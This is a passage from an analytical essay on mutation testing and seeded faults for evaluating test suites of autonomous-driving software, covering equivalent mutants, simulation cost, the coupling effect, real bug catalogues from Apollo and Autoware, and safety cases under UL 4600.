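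Shin's paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments. One weakness of the proposal is that the mutant hides the vehicle on a timer, whereas a real perception module might lose it in glare or heavy rain. A suite of drives in clear weather could strongly kill the mutant without including any conditions in which perception would fail. Strong kills show that a wrong message would be dangerous in some of the suite's situations, but not that any situation in the suite would cause one.

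### Which mutants a suite should kill

Shin proposes treating a mutant as equivalent if no test in the suite kills it even weakly. The car's safety mechanisms may have absorbed the fault, as when the planner relies on laser scans and ignores an error from the camera. But the mutant may also have survived because the suite is poor.

Suppose there are 20 mutants, ten that hide vehicles and ten that hide pedestrians. A suite without pedestrians can't kill the pedestrian mutants, so the rule removes them as equivalent. If the suite strongly kills eight of the vehicle mutants, its score is 8/10 = 80%. The testers then add a drive with pedestrians, which weakly kills all ten of the removed mutants and strongly kills three of them. The score falls to 11/20 = 55% although the suite has improved, so testers aiming for a high score would do better to leave pedestrians out.

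They can avoid this by judging equivalence on a separate, much broader set of drives. Kavak and colleagues do something similar for the ventilation models. A tool generates a wide range of inputs from the original model, and a surviving mutant counts as "likely equivalent" only if its outputs match the original's on all of them. This took too long on large models. Filters for particular mutation operators worked better, because three operators produced most of the equivalent mutants.

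For a driving system, an easy first step would be to check whether the mutation ever altered a message. For example, if a mutant hides pedestrians but no test in the suite includes one, its survival is not evidence of equivalence. Comparing control outputs also requires a tolerance or repeated runs to account for variation in the simulator.

Shin's other rule is that every remaining mutant is killable, so an adequate suite must kill it strongly. Bartocci and colleagues' results give this rule some support, since every mutant that changed the output of their two models could also be made to violate the property. However, their mutations lasted for the whole simulation, while Shin's can be brief. If the mutant in the example hid the stationary vehicle for only a tenth of a second, the range of distances that produces a strong kill would shrink from 15 metres to 1.5. Testers who fail to find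 a drive that strongly kills a mutant can't easily tell whether one exists.

For some mutants, a strong kill almost certainly doesn't exist. A mutant that reports every obstacle as 10% closer than it is would make the car brake earlier. The control output would change in many drives, but the car would be less likely to hit anything ahead. If the safety rules forbid only collisions with objects ahead, testers could search indefinitely without finding a strong kill.

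Bartocci and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it excludes from the score any mutant that cannot violate the property in a test the original passes, even if the mutant's behaviour differs in other ways. No general procedure can identify all such mutants, so in practice the score would still depend on how hard testers had searched.

### Computing cost

Mutation testing requires running many versions of the same software, which *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) describes as impractical with physical robots. Simulation makes it possible but slow. For example, running 100 scenarios on each of 42 mutants would take 4,200 drives, or 105 hours at 1.5 minutes per drive. Running each drive ten times to allow for variation between runs would take 1,050 hours, about 44 days on one computer.

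Kavak and colleagues completed more runs than this (324 mutants with 21 tests each) in only 3.6 hours, because each run took about two seconds. At 1.5 minutes per run, the same experiment would have taken 170 hours.

Shin suggests that testing of a mutant stop as soon as one test kills it. Surviving mutants still have to go through every test. If half of the 42 mutants survive, as they did in the 2019 experiment under the path oracle, they account for 2,100 of the 4,200 drives, so stopping early can cut the total time by at most half.

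Using fewer mutants may help more. In Laurent and colleagues' 2019 results, the multipliers 0 and 10 covered every weight that all seven multipliers covered, under each of the three oracles. Twelve mutants would have been enough, which would cut the estimate for 100 scenarios from 105 hours to 30. But this was clear only after the experiment, and it may not hold for other scenarios. The milder multipliers also provide information that the extreme ones don't, since a decision that flips when a weight changes by 10% was a close one.

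The time mutation takes matters when testers compare it with other criteria. They can calculate situation coverage from the maps or the records of drives they have already run, but scoring 100 drives with 42 mutants takes 4,200 more drives. A random generator could have tried 4,300 drives in the same time. To justify that time, a suite chosen by mutation would have to find more faults than a random suite 43 times its size. The time is easier to justify if developers rerun the tests after every change to the software, because they select the suite once and save time on each rerun. But they may have to score the suite again if the changes alter how the planner makes decisions.

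### Circular evaluation

It is easy to guarantee that a mutation-based criterion will succeed in an evaluation, by seeding faults that resemble the mutants. In the parked van example, the planner's choice flips whenever w₁ is more than 1.6 times its original value. If a test kills the mutant with w₁ doubled, the planner will therefore also change course in that test when experimenters seed a fault that triples w₁. A suite chosen to kill weight mutants would beat a random suite on such faults, but the result would only confirm that the suite had been selected for sensitivity to the weights.

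Hazard analysis can introduce the same problem less visibly. Suppose researchers derive both the mutants and the faults for the evaluation from one STPA study, and the analysts did not consider over-wide vehicles. The suite could kill all the mutants and expose all the seeded faults, and the car could still hit a truck carrying a prefabricated house.

Researchers would learn more by choosing tests with one kind of mutant and evaluating them with faults of another kind, seeded by people who had not seen the mutants. For example, they could choose one suite by weight coverage and another at random, using the same computing time for each, and then seed faults in the code that predicts other vehicles' movements. Real faults, like those that Chen and colleagues used for Java programs, would be better still. The bug records of Apollo and Autoware are a possible source for driving systems, but researchers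 would have to reproduce each bug in a simulator before checking whether a suite finds it.

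## What seeded faults can show about real ones

Suppose that one criterion's test suites clearly exposed more seeded faults than random suites did. It would still take several more steps to conclude that the criterion makes driving safer. The full argument consists of five claims:

1. The criterion's suites expose more seeded faults than other suites that cost the same.
2. Suites that are better at exposing seeded faults are also better at exposing real ones.
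3. An advantage in simulation carries over to the road.
4. The advantage holds for other vehicles and other versions of the criterion.
5. Finding more faults in this way leads to fewer accidents.

The York experiments with cars did not establish the first claim. The second claim still matters for interpreting them, because a null result is evidence about real faults only if seeded faults are a fair substitute for them.

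### The coupling effect

A mutant contains one small mistake, such as a wrong sign, while a real fault may involve a hundred lines of code. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch complex ones. The idea is that a test sensitive enough to reveal a slightly wrong calculation should also reveal a badly wrong one.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they prepared two versions of the program that differed only in the fix, and two test suites that differed only in a test that exposes the fault. They then made 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions. For 262 of the faults (73%), the suite with the exposing test killed more mutants than the suite without it.

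This design tests the coupling effect in reverse. It shows that a test that exposes a real fault usually kills extra mutants, but not that every test that kills those mutants would expose the fault. Some of the extra kills came from executing more code. Fault-exposing tests that reached new statements killed 28 extra mutants on average. The 258 that reached no new statements killed only two on average, and 105 of them killed none.

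Just and colleagues inspected the 95 faults for which the tests killed no extra mutants. For 32 of them, they suggested a new or stronger mutation operator, such as one that swaps two arguments. They saw no suitable operator for the other 63. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and developers had to modify or rewrite it. Another seven involved surplus code, which a mutant could imitate only by adding specific unnecessary lines.

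In a second experiment, the researchers generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that exposed the fault killed significantly more mutants than those that missed it, even counting only mutants in code both suites executed. However, the researchers did not compare suites of equal size.

In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) measured how test suite size affects the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection. They used 231 Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites for each suite size. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of the same size.

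A criterion can be useful despite a low correlation, so Papadakis and colleagues also compared the suites with the highest mutation scores to all suites of the same size.

| | Java faults | C faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults studied | 231 | 68 |
| Faults that the top 10% of suites found significantly more often | 138 | 59 |
| Average gain in the chance of detection, top 25% of suites | 8 points | 18 points |
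| Average gain in the chance of detection, top 10% of suites | 11 points | 46 points |

The average gains include only faults with a significant improvement, so they overstate the benefit for a typical fault. Even so, the results suggest that killing more mutants helps testers find real faults, especially when mutation scores are near the top of their range.

Papadakis and colleagues also explain why the correlation is weak. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the real fault, but fewer than 1% of all mutants did. If 5 of 1,000 mutants resemble a fault, killing them adds half a percentage point to the mutation score, and chance differences in how many of the other 995 are killed can easily outweigh that.

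The same finding is a problem for experiments with few seeded faults. If experimenters picked seven mutants at random, the chance that at least one behaved like a particular real fault would be under 7%. The York researchers chose their faults by hand, which may be better or worse than picking at random. Andrews, Briand and Labiche found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005) that mutants resembled real faults, while hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect. However, according to Just and colleagues, only one of the programs in that study contained real faults, and a later study of the same program with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

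The coupling effect remains a hypothesis for driving systems. Shin writes that researchers have validated it mainly in traditional software and that it may not hold where accidents arise from interactions between modules. He calls for controlled experiments and an open catalogue of real faults like the one that Just and colleagues built for Java.

Building a set of reproducible real faults for driving systems would be hard. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate fixes and could reproduce and isolate only 357 of the faults, although their programs came with thousands of quick tests. Researchers would need to find a simulated drive that reliably exposes each driving fault. They would also have to run that drive on every mutant, several times if the simulator's results vary.

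### How seeded faults compare with recorded bugs

Without such experiments, researchers can at least compare seeded faults with bugs that developers have fixed. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs from the public records of Apollo and Autoware. Two researchers independently examined each fix and labelled the bug's root cause, its symptoms and the part of the system it affected.

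The table groups their root causes. A bug has a driving symptom if it affected speed, lane position, turning, stopping, predicted paths, localisation, or the handling of traffic lights or obstacles. The driving-symptom column sums the published counts for each cause and symptom.

| Root cause | All bugs | With driving symptoms | Closest seeded fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 139 | 70 | Often none |
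| Wrong assignment, calculation or condition | 106 | 48 | Ordinary code mutants |
| Missing condition check | 20 | 9 | Deletion of an existing check |
| Wrong configuration | 136 | 5 | Mostly none, since 79 broke the build |
| Wrong documentation | 49 | 0 | None |
| Memory, data, interfaces and other causes | 49 | 8 | Specialised mutants or altered messages |
| Total | 499 | 140 | |

Most of these bugs, such as compilation errors and mistakes in manuals, don't affect how a car drives, so they are irrelevant to a comparison of driving tests. Ordinary code mutants resemble about a third of the 140 bugs with driving symptoms. The faults that the York researchers seeded in their cars, such as misplaced waypoints and overly strict thresholds, mostly belong to this group too.

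Half of the 140 bugs were wrong algorithms, and fixing one took 104 lines of code on average. Wrong algorithms were also the largest group of Java faults that Just and colleagues could not match with any mutation operator. But they reviewed only the faults without extra kills, so their results don't show how often wrong algorithms are coupled to mutants.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later catalogue of 1,331 fixes (338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware), seems to show a closer match between seeded and real faults. It sorts the fixes by how the code changed. Changes to method calls account for 24% of the patterns, "if" statements for 18% and assignments for 15%. Mutation operators can make many such changes. However, the study includes only fixes that changed a single file, which excludes many of the larger repairs.

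They also classified the fixes by purpose. Of these patterns, 14% corrected the way data passes through the system, and another 6.5% fixed the integration of modules. Some of these bugs probably resemble corrupted messages between modules more than altered lines of code. Zampetti and colleagues (2022) warn that general-purpose mutants may not fully capture faults in sensors and their interfaces, and that systems combining software with physical parts may need their own types of mutants.

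A fault can look unlike any mutant and still be coupled to one. In one Autoware bug, when the latest message from perception was too old, the software cleared the signals from an external source instead of the signals in that message. The four types of operator that Just and colleagues used could not have produced this mistake, because none replaces one variable with another. But deleting the line that clears the signals from the corrected code creates a mutant with a similar effect, since the outdated signals stay in use. A drive in which perception messages arrive late and the old signals make the car drive incorrectly would expose both the real bug and the mutant.

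Researchers therefore distinguish between looking like a real fault and behaving like one. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, note that some recent tools use machine learning to seed faults that look like real ones, on the assumption that this makes them realistic. But a seeded fault's value for judging a test suite depends on whether the same tests expose both it and the real fault.

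### Missing behaviour

Seeded faults are particularly limited as a test of situation coverage. Alexander and colleagues expected situation coverage to be especially good at finding mistakes in the specification of how a vehicle should behave, such as having no plan for snow, but most seeded faults change something the car already does. In the 2021 and 2023 York experiments, the faults altered thresholds for detecting vehicles and braking. In the 2019 experiment, the fault closest to a missing behaviour made the car check for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking. The guided maps had one of their largest leads on that fault, but their longer routes may explain it.

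Small omissions are common among real bugs. In the 1,331 fixes to Apollo and Autoware, developers added a condition to handle a special case 147 times and changed an existing condition 123 times. Larger omissions are probably missing from both catalogues, because the researchers searched for changes that developers had described with words such as "fix" or "bug". A developer who adds support for over-wide vehicles would probably describe that as a new feature.

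Experimenters could imitate an omission by deleting a capability. Suppose a planner accounts for the width of other vehicles. If experimenters remove that code so that the planner treats every vehicle as a standard car, it will behave just like a planner whose developers never thought about width. The deletion has to be narrow, because almost any test suite will reveal a broad one. For example, a car that can't detect pedestrians at all will fail as soon as one steps into the road.

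One objection is that a deleted capability leaves traces that a true omission doesn't. The specification may still require the car to handle wide vehicles, so requirements coverage would lead testers to the fault. To compare the two criteria fairly, experimenters would have to delete the requirement too.

A more serious objection is that experimenters can delete only features that somebody thought to build. If they also design the situation space, they will probably include an axis for whatever the deleted feature handles. Suppose one random drive in 200 includes an over-wide vehicle, and a quarter of those drives are on a road narrow enough for its width to matter. A suite of 100 random drives then has a 12% chance of including the dangerous combination. A suite that covers every pairing of vehicle width and road width is certain to include it, but if the testers didn't list vehicle width,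 their guided suite's chance is also about 12%. The experiment would therefore mainly measure whether the testers had thought of wide vehicles.

The people who choose the deletions should therefore not see the situation space, and the designers of that space should not know what will be deleted. Researchers could also use real omissions from a driving system's history, which nobody chose to suit an experiment. They could take a version of Apollo or Autoware from before developers added some capability and check which suites reveal that it is missing.

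The null results with altered parameters provide little evidence about omissions. An overly strict threshold for detecting vehicles can cause a crash whenever the car meets another vehicle, so random tests find it easily. We would expect guided and random tests to score similarly on such faults whether or not situation coverage is good at finding missing behaviour. The results are evidence against the broader claim that suites chosen for situation coverage find more faults of every kind. They don't support the narrower claim about omissions either, because these experiments did not test it.

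### From the simulator to the road

The York experiments took place entirely in simulation, so their results apply to real driving only if the differences between test suites seen in simulation also hold on the road. There is good reason to doubt this, because Sorokin and colleagues found that tests often fail in one simulator and pass in another. A real road differs from a simulator in more ways than two simulators differ from each other.

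The comparison arguably doesn't require every simulated failure to occur on the road. If the simulator prevents both suites from detecting a tenth of the faults, the better suite will usually still detect more of the rest. The effects of some faults also depend little on how realistic the simulator is. A planner with a wrong sign in its braking calculation will make the same mistake on a road if it receives the same inputs.

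Kim and colleagues' DriveFuzz provides some evidence that simulated failures can reveal real defects. The tool found 18 bugs in Autoware, 17 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed eight when the study appeared. It also found three bugs in the simulator itself. The Autoware bugs were in code that can also run on a real car, but the results don't show how often they would cause trouble on a road.

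A simulator's flaws are least likely to affect both suites equally when one suite is coverage-guided. A generator that balances six levels of rain will choose the heaviest rain more often than one that follows the local climate. Suppose the guided suite finds eight seeded faults in simulation and the random suite finds six, but three of the eight appear only because of how the simulator renders rain. Without those three, the guided suite would find five, one fewer than the random suite.

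Researchers could use a real car on a closed track to test whether the drives that expose a seeded fault in simulation also tend to expose it on the track. They would seed the fault in the car, choose a sample of drives from each suite, and repeat those drives with soft obstacles. A few dozen drives could be enough for this comparison, though not to measure the car's accident rate.

### Other vehicles and other situation spaces

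A result about "situation coverage" is specific to one car, one list of situations and one way of generating tests. Hawkins and Alexander's 216 combinations of distances have almost nothing in common with Tahir and Alexander's 20 million combinations of weather, road surface and traffic, so one of these criteria may work even if the other fails.

Running more tests on the same car doesn't solve this problem, because those tests don't show how much the difference varies between cars. In a study of ordinary software, Just and colleagues found that mutation score predicted the detection of real faults significantly better than statement coverage did in four of five programs. In the fifth, a date and time library, the difference wasn't significant. Researchers who had studied only that program might have concluded that mutants offered no advantage over statement coverage.

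Where data are scarce, the kind of theory Alexander and colleagues ask for, one that explains why the divisions between situations matter, could support a broader conclusion. For example, an axis for vehicle width makes sense for any planner that calculates whether a gap is wide enough. An axis for the distance between the target and the previous junction is much harder to justify for cars other than the one in the 2019 experiment.

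### Estimating how many faults remain

Developers whose test suites find more faults don't necessarily know how many are left. Sundell, Torkar and colleagues point out that developers who follow every step of a safety standard still have no figure for the faults that may remain. Harlan Mills proposed error seeding in 1972 as a way to estimate that number.

For example, if testers find 15 of 20 seeded faults and 6 native faults (ones already in the software), they estimate that there are 6 / 0.75 = 8 native faults in total, two of which remain undetected.

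The estimate depends on native faults being as easy to find as seeded ones. The table shows how many native faults would remain, given the same test results, if testers had found a different share of native faults than of seeded ones.

| Actual share of native faults found | Native faults in total | Native faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 75%, as for seeded faults | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
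| 30% | 20 | 14 |

The test results don't show which row is correct. The 2019 York experiment shows how wrong the estimate can be. Both generators found all seven seeded faults, so the formula implies that they had also found every native fault. But the researchers had deliberately chosen easy faults, and the car often had accidents even with no seeded faults.

Testers can estimate the number of faults without seeding any by having two teams search separately for native ones. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it found half of all faults, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. This assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent. If some faults are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be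 too low. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this is a real danger, since programmers who worked separately often made mistakes that showed up on the same inputs.

### Accident rates and safety cases

Even an exact count of the remaining faults would not give an accident rate, because some faults cause accidents more often than others. Suppose one test suite leads developers to repair ten faults that each cause an accident once every 10 million kilometres, and another leads them to repair a single fault that causes one every 100,000 kilometres. Repairing the single fault prevents ten times as many accidents as repairing the other ten. Bug records are of little use for weighting faults by danger. Garcia and colleagues found that only five of 499 reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, although they thought many of the bugs with driving symptoms were probably dangerous.

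The mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to certain changes, while the accident rate depends on the faults the car actually has and how often traffic triggers them, so killing every mutant doesn't put an upper limit on the accident rate. To estimate such a limit statistically, testers need drives that are a fair sample of real use. If a car completes n hours of such driving without an accident, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per hour, assuming accidents occur independently and at a constant rate.

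Suppose a suite of 500 drives of a minute and a half each kills every mutant, and the original car passes every test. The testers chose the drives to kill mutants, so they aren't a fair sample of driving. Even if they were, 12.5 hours of driving would only show that the car has fewer than about 0.24 accidents per hour, or about one every four hours. Alexander and colleagues cite the view that testing alone can't support a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure per 10,000 hours. By the same calculation, even that claim would take about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure.

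A high mutation score can still make passing the tests stronger evidence against a fault. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a planner has a serious fault. If their test suite would expose such a fault half of the time, passing every test lowers the chance to 33%. If the suite would expose it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. Mutants can help engineers estimate how sensitive their tests are, provided that tests which kill mutants would also catch the real fault. They can't justify a figure of 90% for faults that behave unlike any mutant, which may include missing capabilities.

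Such evidence can form part of a safety case, which UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write. UL describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, argument and evidence that a vehicle, together with everything else that contributes to its safety, is acceptably safe to deploy. For example, developers might claim that the car brakes for stationary vehicles and cite passed tests as evidence. A reviewer could ask whether those tests would have failed if the car hadn't braked. The developers could answer by hiding a stationary vehicle from the planner, or weakening the planner's braking command, and showing that the tests then fail.

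This answer supports one claim in a much larger argument. According to its scope statement, UL 4600 (UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*) sets requirements that are necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Its lists of topics to consider are not exhaustive either, and design teams should add whatever is relevant to their vehicle. A set of mutants can also omit hazards, so teams should extend it in the same way.

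Other standards distinguish two kinds of problem, and seeded faults represent one better than the other. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes ISO 26262 as dealing with hardware and software failures and ISO 21448 as dealing with functional deficiencies, where the intended functions are inadequate. A flipped bit or a mutated line of code belongs mainly to the first kind. Altered code provides much weaker evidence about functional deficiencies, such as a car having no plan for snow.

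Surviving mutants are often more informative than killed ones because they show which claims a test suite can't support. Similarly, Alexander and colleagues consider it impractical to prove by experiment that a test adequacy criterion is adequate for safety-critical use, but entirely possible to reveal its limitations. They cite, for example, researchers who used mutation testing to find weaknesses in test sets that complied with the aviation standard DO-178B.
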